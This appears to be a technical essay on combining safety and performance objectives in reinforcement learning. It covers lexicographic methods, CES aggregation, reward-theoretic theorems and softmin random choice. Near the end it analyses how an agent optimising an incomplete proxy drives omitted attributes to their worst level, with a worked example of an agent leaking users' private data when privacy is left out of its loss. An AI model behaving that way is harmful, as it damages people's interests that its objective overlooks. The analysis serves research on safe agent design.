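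| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 12 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 9 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CPQ | 7 of 12 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

LexiSafe earned the highest average reward, but two other methods also stayed within every limit and had much lower costs. LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and performance, had a lower cost than LexiSafe on eleven of the twelve tasks, while LexiSafe had the higher reward on eight. LexiSafe's result is better if costs below the limit do no harm, but if less cost is always safer, a strict safety-first rule would rank it third. The limit applies to the average cost, so a task can count as safe even if some runs exceed the limit.

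One theorem in LexiSafe limits how far the policy from the safety phase can exceed the permitted cost, and another limits how much reward the final policy can miss, but neither limits the final policy's cost. LexiSafe assumes that the policy stays safe during the reward phase and relies on λ to keep it safe. The experiments support this assumption on average.

### Speed, crashes and the case against sums

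For the version with several costs, Yang and colleagues used a driving simulator with separate costs for crashes and speed. They trained one agent to reduce the crash cost first, then the speed cost, and then to increase reward. They trained another to reduce the speed cost before the crash cost. For both agents, the higher-priority cost fell first while the other stayed relatively high. The second cost then fell while the first stayed within its limit, and reward rose last. Both agents ended within both limits.

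The team then compared LexiSafe with an ordinary offline method that maximised

reward − w₁ × crash cost − w₂ × speed cost.

They fixed the speed weight w₂ at 1 and tried crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. They also report that at a weight of 1, the agent often broke the crash limit to gain reward. Larger weights did not reliably reduce violations, and no setting matched LexiSafe's safety. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the exact size of the difference is hard to determine.

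This is evidence that tuning one weight can fail, but it doesn't show that weighted sums fail in general. The comparison covers one driving task and one learning method, and the speed weight never changed. Besides its safety phases, LexiSafe had the advantage of adjusting its penalties during training, while the baseline's weights stayed fixed. Separating the two effects would have required testing adjustable penalties without the safety phases.

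Large weights can also disrupt training. The baseline imitates each recorded action in proportion to an exponential of its estimated advantage. With a crash weight of 5,000 and the setting β = 1 that the team used for LexiSafe, a difference of 0.01 in expected crash cost changes the exponent by 50. Unless the program caps the exponentials, a few recorded actions then dominate training, and small errors in their estimated cost have large effects. The sum might therefore rank policies correctly and still be a poor training signal. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their slow simulated car, which was trained using a weight taken from an agent that had learned to drive well.

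The experiment by Rietz and colleagues is a cleaner test of priorities because its only change was to replace the ban with a penalty. But it too shows only that one penalty failed in one task. The contrast between priorities and weighted sums is also less sharp than these experiments suggest, because LexiSafe and the policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues both enforce priorities by computing each update from a weighted sum. They adjust the weights during training, so they don't require guessing one weight in advance.

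### Switching between two scores

Another way to give safety priority is to use one score at a time. In 2023, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or the prompt was marked as safety-related, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

On an ordinary prompt, an unsafe response therefore always earned a reward below 0.15, however helpful it was. Above the threshold, differences in safety had no effect. The rule did not always rank safe responses above unsafe ones, because it could score an unsafe response on safety and a safe one on helpfulness. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 would earn a higher reward than a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.10.

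The running example shows the same effect with a safety threshold of 0.5. A and B pass, so their scores are their performance achievements, 0.30 and 0.64. C fails, so its score is its safety achievement, 0.35. The agent chooses B. If B is unavailable, it chooses C over A, even though C fails the safety test and A passes. To enforce the priority, the designer would have to score every failing action below every passing one, for instance by subtracting 1 from the scores of those that fail.

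### Which rule fits human drivers

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, used the same kind of switch to model human drivers. They compared the switch with a weighted sum on drone recordings of 1,667 interactions at an intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing. In each interaction, a driver had to decide whether to wait or proceed.

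The team gave each possible action a score from −1 to 1 for safety and another for progress. In the weighted model, drivers judge an action by a weighted sum of the two scores. In the threshold model, which the team calls satisficing, drivers judge an action by its progress score if its safety score is above a personal threshold, and by its safety score otherwise. For each decision, the team looked for a weight or threshold that would make the driver's choice the best one.

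The answer also depends on how drivers reason about each other. Under the Nash model, each driver chooses the best response to what the others do. Under the other two models, drivers ignore what others are likely to do and compare actions by their best outcome in one model and their worst outcome in the other. The team found suitable weights for every decision under all three models. The table shows how often the team found a suitable threshold.

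| How drivers reason | Intersection | Roundabout | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Best outcome | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Worst outcome | 72.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

The perfect result for weights is weak evidence about why people choose as they do, because weights can explain almost any choice. If a driver chooses between two actions and responds to a known action by the other driver, some weight explains the choice unless the chosen action is worse on both criteria.

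As a stricter test, the team used 80 per cent of the data to learn how weights and thresholds varied with the manoeuvre, location, speed and assumed reasoning, then predicted the remaining decisions. They repeated this with 30 random splits. The weighted model was more accurate at the intersection and the roundabout, while the threshold model was more accurate at the crossing. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that thresholds describe drivers better when they are especially cautious, as they are around pedestrians. That is plausible, but the crossing supplied only about 58 test decisions per split, and it differs from the other locations in other ways too.

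Both models predicted better than a sum with equal weights in every situation. Because the equal weights could not adapt to the situation, this is stronger evidence that adapting helps than that either rule is good.

The team also concluded that drivers tend to focus on either safety or progress, because the estimated safety weights clustered near the extremes. The estimation method may have produced much of this pattern. In the paper's example, a driver turning right can wait, which scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, or turn in front of an accelerating car, which scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress. Any safety weight above 0.39 explains waiting, and any weight below it explains turning. From each range, the team selected the weight that gave the chosen action its highest score, so a driver who waited was assigned a weight of 1 and a driver who turned was assigned 0. A driver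 whose true weight was 0.5 would wait, and would therefore appear to care only about safety.

The thresholds have a similar problem, although they clustered near zero and seemed more stable. In the same example, any threshold from −0.9 to 1 would explain why the driver waited. The team plotted the midpoint of each such range, here 0.05, but the driver's real threshold could be anywhere in that range.

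Safety weights differed significantly between speed groups in 72 per cent of comparisons, and thresholds in 42 per cent. Where they differed, faster drivers had lower values. The recordings cannot show whether people drive fast because they care less about safety or whether speed changes how they choose, so the team recommends a controlled experiment.

These results do not show which rule is safe for an artificial driver. The models were scored on how well they predicted what people did, so correctly predicting a reckless turn counted as much as correctly predicting a careful one. The method also assumes that each choice was the best one for some weight or threshold, so it treats a driver's mistake as a preference for progress. An agent that copied the fitted weights would give safety less importance at higher speeds, when a collision would do more harm. The poor predictions of a model in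 which drivers always wait for others are not evidence that waiting is dangerous. To compare the rules' safety, researchers would have to let agents drive by each rule and count the collisions and near misses.

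## Combining losses over time and under uncertainty

The models of human driving judge one decision at a time. An agent usually makes many decisions in a row, and chance affects their results, so its designer must also decide when to combine the losses. The agent can combine them at every step, at the end of each run, or after averaging each loss over many runs. The timing matters with a CES function but not with a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

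### Before or after averaging

Suppose the achievements for safety and performance are equally likely to be (1, 0), which is safe but useless, or (0, 1), which is useful but disastrous. Each outcome has a geometric mean of 0, so the expected geometric mean is 0. But the expected achievements are (0.5, 0.5), and their geometric mean is 0.5.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng et al., 2022) compares this coin with a policy that always achieves slightly less than 0.5 on both criteria. An agent that averages each criterion before combining them prefers the coin, although the coin never produces an acceptable result, while an agent that combines the criteria before averaging prefers the reliable policy.

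The same thing happens over time. If an agent's achievements alternate between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their geometric mean is 0.3 at every step, but the geometric mean of their time averages is 0.5. The table also includes the lottery between A and C from the discussion of weighted sums.

| Case | Combine, then average | Average, then combine | Equal-weight sum, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
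| Coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A with probability 0.49, otherwise C | 0.560 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| B | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

An agent narrowly prefers the lottery to B if it averages first, but clearly prefers B if it combines first. A CES function is concave for any ρ up to 1, so combining first never gives a higher score than averaging first. Combining first gives what researchers call the expected scalarised return, and averaging first gives the scalarised expected return. *AETDICE* (2026) proposes a common framework for the two and notes that they lead to fundamentally different optimal policies.

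### Which order suits a safety loss

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) matches each order, averaging first or combining first, to a type of problem. A company that edits thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, so it can average each criterion before combining them. A patient undergoes a treatment only once and cares about that one result, so an agent choosing the treatment should combine the criteria for each possible result before averaging. Most safety losses resemble the patient's case, because a safe run does not repair the damage done in another.

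Combining losses at every step suits harm that depends on a single moment. The risk of injury in a car crash rises steeply with the force of the impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash. However, this method can undervalue a step that is useful only because of what follows. If a robot stops to check that a room is empty, its performance achievement for that step may be zero. The geometric mean for that step is then also zero, which is no higher than the score for a disaster.

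Some harms occur on several timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues use the example of three workers who share three toxic tasks for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. The skills are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and the toxicities are 70, 25 and 10. Each worker's score falls along an S-shaped curve, centred on a dose of 25 for a day and 400 for a month, and the team's score is the sum of the three workers' scores.

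The team trained a different algorithm for each order. The one that combined scores daily kept workers on tasks that matched their skills. The one that combined them monthly rotated tasks so everyone's total stayed near 400. The one that averaged over many months protected the two skilled workers and often gave the most toxic task to the least skilled. A fourth algorithm maximised the product of all three scores and gave that worker the most toxic task even more often.

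These differences may come more from the algorithms than from the order of combination. The next table applies the team's formulas to three schedules, leaving out random variation. Without that variation, the monthly and long-run scores are equal, so the product counts the monthly score twice.

| Schedule | Daily score | Monthly score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks always match skills | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
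| Least skilled worker always has the worst task | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
| Rotation with equal monthly doses | 2.71 | 1.40 | 5.3 |

The balanced rotation has the lowest monthly score, although the monthly algorithm learned something close to it. The product favours matching tasks to skills, but its algorithm did not find that solution. Mertens and colleagues trained each method three times and present the experiment only as an illustration.

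No schedule can keep all three workers' monthly doses at or below 400, because even if they share the exposure equally, each receives at least about 406. The curve flattens at high doses, so once one worker is far above the limit, more exposure hardly lowers the score. Adding the workers' monthly or long-run scores therefore favors overexposing one worker to reduce the others' doses. Adding their daily scores does not, because matching tasks to skills keeps every daily dose below 25.

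### Why sums fit the Bellman equation

Most methods for planning several steps ahead rely on the Bellman equation. It defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over the possible outcomes. The agent can therefore solve a long problem one step at a time, working back from the end.

This works because rewards add up. Whatever the agent has already collected contributes the same amount to every option, so it cancels when the agent compares them. A weighted sum of several totals keeps this property:

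Σ wᵢ(pastᵢ + futureᵢ) = Σ wᵢpastᵢ + Σ wᵢfutureᵢ.

When a CES function is applied to the totals, past results can affect which action is best, because the exchange rate between safety and performance depends on the ratio of the totals. Suppose an agent has one step left and maximises the geometric mean of its total safety and performance achievements. It can inspect its work, which adds 1 to safety, or continue working, which adds 1 to performance. If the totals so far are 4 for safety and 1 for performance, inspecting gives √(5 × 1) = 2.24 and working gives √(4 × 2) = 2.83, so it should work. If the totals are 1 for safety and 4 for performance, it should inspect. An agent that sees only its current situation, and not the totals, cannot choose correctly in both cases.

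*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives this failure of the Bellman equation as the reason many traditional methods do not work when an agent combines losses before averaging. The usual remedy is to include the running totals in the agent's description of its situation. But with 1,000 situations and two totals that can each take 100 values, the agent must distinguish ten million cases.

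Fan and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even without chance. They start from the task of dividing items among people to maximize the geometric mean of everyone's total benefit. An agent that receives one item at each step and chooses who gets it faces the same task. Computer scientists already knew that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best division, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The same is therefore true for the agent. The proof allows any number of people, so it may not apply to an agent with only two coarsely measured losses.

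Averaging first is easier. Dima and colleagues use the fact that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected totals. An agent that cares only about expected totals therefore does not need to remember its past losses, although it may have to randomise.

Dima and colleagues also do not apply the Bellman equation to a combined loss. Their agent calculates the expected total of each quantity separately, using one Bellman equation for the whole list. It calculates forward-looking safety measures, such as disordering potential, with similar equations and combines them only when it chooses an action. The agent still needs some memory, because it updates its target after each step. A designer could replace their weighted sum of safety measures with a CES function or a filter without changing these equations. But the agent would apply that rule to one choice at a time,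 which does not guarantee the best combined loss over the whole task.

Non-additive rules also complicate reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that applying a non-linear function to a mix of these shaping rewards and the real rewards may distort the result. The designer may have to track the shaping rewards as a separate objective.

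### What a single reward can express

Designers often hope to avoid these difficulties by writing the whole goal as one reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied when this is possible with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. They considered rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank every pair of policies in the same way as such a rule only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

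If an agent ranks policies by the geometric mean of expected achievements, a policy that always yields (1, 0) ties with one that always yields (0, 1), but tossing a coin between them is better than either. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected total would be halfway between those of the two policies, so if they tie, the coin toss must tie with them too.

Skalse and Abate show that lexicographic order fails the test, as do ranking by the worst criterion, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold. The exceptions are trivial, such as ranking by the worst criterion when the same criterion is always the worst.

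They suggest that, intuitively, these rules may require an agent to remember its past rewards. The theorem does not depend on this intuition, which does not explain the result for rules based on expected totals, where randomising can replace memory. For example, an agent that repeatedly chooses between one unit of safety and one unit of performance can equalise the expected totals by tossing a coin at each step.

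Despite the theorem, designers can always use a single reward to make any one deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simple construction, with a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do in every situation. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to match because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

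A cautious designer concerned with a single total might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, and could express this with a concave function of the total. In a second theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot reproduce such a function across all possible histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. For example, the reward can penalise the square of the harm at each step, but not the square of the accumulated harm. This limit no longer applies if the agent's state records enough of the past, because the reward at the end can then be any function of the total.

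Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a goal. The first four are the axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for choices between lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R.
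- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

These axioms guarantee that each history can be given a number so that the expected value of these numbers ranks all lotteries. The reward for a step could be the change in that number, but calculating it may require the full history. A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. Without discounting, this axiom means that if two futures are equally likely, the agent does not care which one comes after an extra event.

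A geometric mean of totals violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the two futures would bring safety and performance totals of (1, 4) and (4, 1), and the event adds 3 to safety. Placing the event before the first future gives geometric means of 4 and 2, which average 3. Placing it before the second gives 2 and 2.65, which average 2.32. The averages differ because extra safety raises the geometric mean more when safety would otherwise be low.

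Some safety goals depend on what an agent could do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction to remain able to return to the starting point. Disordering potential is similar because it depends on the most disorder the agent could cause. For one known environment, a designer can work out which situations satisfy such an instruction and write an ordinary reward for them. But Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward works in every environment.

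### Harsanyi's argument for sums

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few conditions on choice under uncertainty lead to a weighted sum. His theorem was about combining the preferences of different people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies it to the objectives of an artificial agent. Its premises are:

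1. The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms of expected utility.
2. The ranking on each criterion satisfies them too.
3. If two lotteries tie on every criterion, they tie overall. This is called Pareto indifference.

The second premise gives each criterion a numerical value whose expectation ranks the lotteries on that criterion. The third means that the overall value of a lottery can depend only on these expected values. The first means that the overall value of a random choice between two lotteries is the average of their overall values, weighted by the probability of each. The overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of the criteria's values, plus a constant. To ensure positive weights, the designer also has to require that improving a lottery on one criterion, with the others unchanged, makes it better overall.

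A geometric mean avoids the conclusion by violating one of the premises. Which one depends on whether the agent first averages over outcomes or first combines the criteria. If it averages first, it violates independence, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie but a coin toss between them is better than either. If it combines first, it can satisfy the first premise but violates Pareto indifference. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an expected achievement of 0.5 on each criterion, as does one between (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the expected geometric mean is 0 for the first toss and 0.5 for the second.

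Each premise is easier to question when the criteria are safety measures instead of people. The first requires a complete ranking, which a designer may not have. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy cannot be compared, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward excludes goals with incommensurable values. A designer may also have no settled view on how much delay is worth accepting to avoid an irreversible side effect. This objection is weaker for an agent that has to act, because its choices still place bounds on its exchange rates. Other designers might accept completeness but reject continuity for catastrophes, which leads to the lexicographic theory below.

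The second premise is plausible for a person with consistent preferences about risk. But a safety measure has no such preferences, and its average may reflect harm poorly, as the lottery between A and C showed. The designer can often fix this by transforming the loss, for instance by squaring it.

No such transformation works for the variance of the apple robot's total, one of the measures Dima and colleagues propose. Always bringing home 0 apples has a variance of zero, as does always bringing home 10, but a fair coin toss between the two has a variance of 25. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two equally good options is always as good as either, so no expected utility can represent a preference for low variance.

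Pareto indifference fails when it matters whether two losses occur together. In the earlier example, harm occurs only if the sandbox and the monitor both fail. Suppose each fails with probability 0.1. The probability of harm is then 0.1 if they always fail together and zero if they never do. Each safeguard is equally likely to fail in both cases, but nobody should be indifferent between them. The designer can restore Pareto indifference by using harm itself as the criterion instead of the failure of each safeguard.

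The theorem allows the exchange rate between the original losses to vary. An agent that maximises the expected value of Σ bᵢgᵢ^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, satisfies all three premises if the designer takes each gᵢ^ρ as the criterion's utility. Each unit of safety is still worth more when safety is low. Applying the CES formula's outer power 1/ρ before averaging breaks the premises, because the result then depends on which losses occur together. Pitis makes a related point about aggregation theorems based on Debreu's axioms. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, they allow a non-linear power, but the values being combined and the combined value cannot then all be expected utilities.

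Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that every criterion uses the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is inappropriate when the parties hold different beliefs. An agent that assesses all its losses with the same model of the world avoids this problem. But the assumption fails if a designer uses a deliberately pessimistic model for safety and a realistic one for performance.

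Adding objectives that have different discount factors causes another difficulty, which Pitis illustrates with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever and 3.20 for playing once and then working forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

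A designer could create the same problem by discounting delay heavily and long-term side effects only slightly. The agent might then keep postponing a safety check it always intends to make. Pitis proves that, in general, no Markov reward can represent the combined objective when the discount factors differ. Even a weighted sum may therefore require memory, though one remembered quantity per objective is enough.

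### What follows without continuity

A designer who thinks that no gain in performance can justify any risk of catastrophe must reject continuity. Suppose P is a fast, safe result, Q is a slow, safe result and R is a catastrophe. The designer ranks P above Q, but ranks any mixture of P and R below Q if R has a nonzero probability, so no mixture is exactly as good as Q.

Hausner's 1954 theorem shows that a lexicographically ordered list of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, even if they violate continuity. The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first utility and uses each later one only to break exact ties among those before it. The theorem does not determine how many utilities the list contains or what they measure.

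Shakerinava and colleagues fill this gap with an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, there is a critically unsafe outcome so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. All four axioms still hold among safe lotteries. They prove that two utilities are then enough, where the first depends only on the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome and the second ranks equally safe lotteries by the expected utility of their safe results.

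To apply this to sequences of decisions, they add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events do not change how the agent ranks possible futures. (A terminal event, after which nothing matters, is the exception.) The result is a version of the Bellman equation for two numbers. If S is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe and U is its second utility, then a safe event with reward r that does not end the sequence leaves S unchanged and turns the second utility into

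Sr + γU.

The current reward counts in proportion to the chance that everything afterwards is safe, so any reward the agent collects before a catastrophe is worth nothing.

Memorylessness excludes some reasonable safety rules, such as a limit on total damage during a task. To allow such a limit, the designer could add the running total of damage to the description of the situation, as with CES functions.

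Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under these lexicographic preferences, some policy is optimal from every starting point, never randomises and depends only on the current situation. Constrained problems are not guaranteed to have such a policy. The researchers attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constraints violate.

The running example shows the violation. Suppose the expected safety loss must not exceed 0.40. A meets this limit and C does not, so the agent prefers A to C. If each option is mixed equally with A, A stays the same, while C becomes a mixture with an expected safety loss of 0.35 and an expected performance loss of 0.36. This mixture meets the limit and performs much better than A, so the agent prefers it to A, which reverses the original preference.

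As stated, the theorem about optimal policies does not cover Safety First. The theorem assumes that every utility has a discount factor below 1, but the equation for the unsafe outcome does not discount the probability of safety. If the task has a fixed number of steps, the agent can still find a deterministic optimal policy by working backward from the last step, although its actions may depend on how many steps remain.

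### A one-in-a-trillion difference in risk

The Safety First axiom has extreme consequences when probabilities differ only slightly. Suppose one plan achieves nothing, and another saves a million lives but raises the probability of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. Unless failing to save those lives also counts as unsafe, the agent must choose the first plan. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the added risk is 0.008 expected deaths. Few people would accept a rule that requires giving up a million lives to avoid that risk.

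The rule is also impractical. No agent can estimate the probability of a catastrophe to twelve decimal places, so estimation error would usually determine which plan looked safer.

A defender of the axiom could point out that tiny risks add up. If an agent accepted such a risk a million times a day, the expected number of catastrophes would reach one after about 2,700 years. If a million copies of the agent did the same, the expected number would be about one per day. This is a good reason to count small risks in every decision, but counting them doesn't require giving safety infinite priority. A large finite weight on catastrophe also counts every added risk, and it still allows the agent to save the million lives.

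Shakerinava and colleagues limit lexicographic objectives to cases where no trade is acceptable. They acknowledge that these objectives are still hard to optimise, and that a simpler single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

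## Choosing at random among low-loss actions

An agent can only weigh the criteria that its designer has listed. If the designer includes side effects and delay in the combined loss but forgets privacy, the agent may choose an action that publishes a user's medical records.

Heitzig warns that designers who merge all the plausible safety criteria they can think of into one loss may well have forgotten something, in which case the combined loss is a misspecified objective like any other. He concludes that the agent should choose partly at random, with a preference for low losses, rather than strictly minimise a combined loss or even the last loss in a sequence of filters.

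### What happens to a forgotten attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose objective leaves out part of what people care about. The state of the world is a list of n attributes, and the model assumes the following:

- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.
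- The agent has a proxy, an objective that rises with each attribute it includes but includes fewer than n of them. The agent moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its maximum or grows without limit.

They prove that if the state settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still higher, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not be at its maximum.

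Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the maximum utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement, reaches about 7.07 on both and zero on the other two, for a utility of 14.1. They find that utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

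A second theorem describes when the damage has no limit. For every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

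In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bounds may prevent the damage. In one of his examples, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Maximising the proxy gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can do harm there too.

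Both objections matter here. The losses compared lie between 0 and 1, so a forgotten loss can't grow without limit, and the second theorem adds little. The first theorem is still a reason for concern, because an agent that can trade freely between criteria may push a forgotten loss to its worst level. On a short menu such as A, B and C, the agent can't make such trades, so forgetting a criterion matters only if the chosen action happens to be bad on it.

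The model supports Heitzig's objection to strict minimisation, but it doesn't show that choosing at random is safe. The theorems apply to any method that eventually maximises the proxy, so they don't cover a random agent that never does. Such an agent could still do much of the same damage while increasing the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The first is to have the agent keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in utility. This is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to update the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this guarantees nothing, because the agent could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. But if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly, people can keep utility rising by putting the attributes that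 currently matter most into the proxy.

How much an agent gains by stopping short of the optimum depends on how wrong its objective is. In July 2024, Heitzig published two further models of damage from misaligned optimisation. In one, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods, based on faulty estimates of how much the household values each. When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three, the budget the agent ranked highest was still the best on average. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, true utility rose with the agent's ranking up to roughly the 95th percentile and then fell sharply, so the agent would have done better to avoid the budgets it ranked highest.

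### The softmin policy

A softmin gives each action a on the menu a probability proportional to

exp(−βL(a)),

where L is the combined loss and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the agent prefers low losses. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the choice approaches strict minimisation. Physicists use the same formula for particles at different energies, with β as the inverse of temperature, so a high temperature means more randomness.

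Only differences in loss matter. An action whose loss is lower by d is e^(βd) times as likely. The effect of β therefore depends on how widely the losses are spread, which a designer may not know in advance. Heitzig suggests setting it automatically for each menu:

β = η/(max L − min L).

The best action is then always e^η times as likely to be chosen as the worst. For it to be 10 times as likely, η must be ln 10, or about 2.3.

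In the running example, B's equal-weight sum is 0.025 higher than C's and A's is 0.040 higher than C's, so β is about 58. If C has a weight of 1, B has a weight of 0.24 and A has a weight of 0.10. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.34 gives the probabilities. The table compares these results with those for the geometric mean, for which β is about 22.

| Combined loss | A | B | C | Average safety loss | Safety loss under strict minimisation |
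|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 7% | 18% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 7% | 71% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Choosing at random lowers the average safety loss under the sum, where strict minimisation selects the least safe action, but raises it under the geometric mean. The choice between the two rules still matters, since C is more than three times as likely under one as under the other.

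After a safety-first filter with 10 per cent slack, only A remains, so the agent always takes it. If A has a serious flaw that the designer overlooked, choosing at random offers no protection. With a fixed safety limit of 0.40, both A and B would pass, and a softmin on performance with odds of 10 to 1 would choose B 91 per cent of the time.

### When most of the apples are rotten

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of random choice with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick will probably be a good apple, but somebody who optimises hard for the wrong quality may end up choosing only among bad ones.

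Suppose an agent has twenty actions. Nineteen have a combined loss of 0.335. The last has a loss of 0.334 because it saves a little time by copying private data to a faster server, and the designer forgot to include privacy in the loss. A strict minimiser always leaks the data. An agent that chooses uniformly at random leaks it 5 per cent of the time, and one that uses a softmin with β = 10 leaks it about as often.

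The automatic setting does much worse here. It turns the difference of 0.001 into the full odds of 10 to 1, so the agent leaks the data 34 per cent of the time. Other methods that set their scale from the actions on the menu can also exaggerate trivial differences.

The worst action always has the same odds against the best, however bad it is, so a large difference can also look small. The number of bad actions matters too. If the menu contains one best action and 100 equally bad ones, each bad action is a tenth as likely as the best, but together they have a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

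The next table compares the automatic setting with a fixed β of 10. The probability in the third row is the total for all the bad actions.

| Combined losses on the menu | Action in question | Automatic β, odds of 10 to 1 | Fixed β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.11 | 9% | 48% |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 0.10 once and 0.90 a hundred times | 0.90 | 91% | 3% |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 9% | 27% |
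| 0.10, 0.20 and 1.00 | 0.20 | 41% | 27% |

In the last two rows, adding a terrible action makes a mediocre one much more likely under the automatic setting. The new action widens the range of losses, which lowers β and brings the probabilities of the other two actions closer together.

These probabilities are more serious when the agent acts repeatedly. An agent that takes a harmful action with probability 1/11 at each step has a 61 per cent chance of taking it at least once in ten steps.

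### Filtering first or fixing β

The simplest reply is to filter the actions before the random draw. An absolute safety threshold can remove all 100 bad actions if they are bad on a criterion the designer has listed. The softmin then spreads the choice over the remaining actions, which offers some protection against unlisted flaws because it reduces the agent's tendency to seek them out.

Fixing β in absolute terms also helps, because the odds between two actions then depend only on the difference in their combined losses. At β = 10, a difference of 0.8 always favors the lower-loss action by about 3,000 to 1, and adding another action doesn't change those odds.

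But to set β, the designer has to know what a given difference in loss means. At β = 10, an agent using the equal-weight sum in the running example would choose C 41 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and A 27 per cent. This is close to a uniform choice because the three sums differ so little. A designer who switched to the geometric mean would have to set β again.

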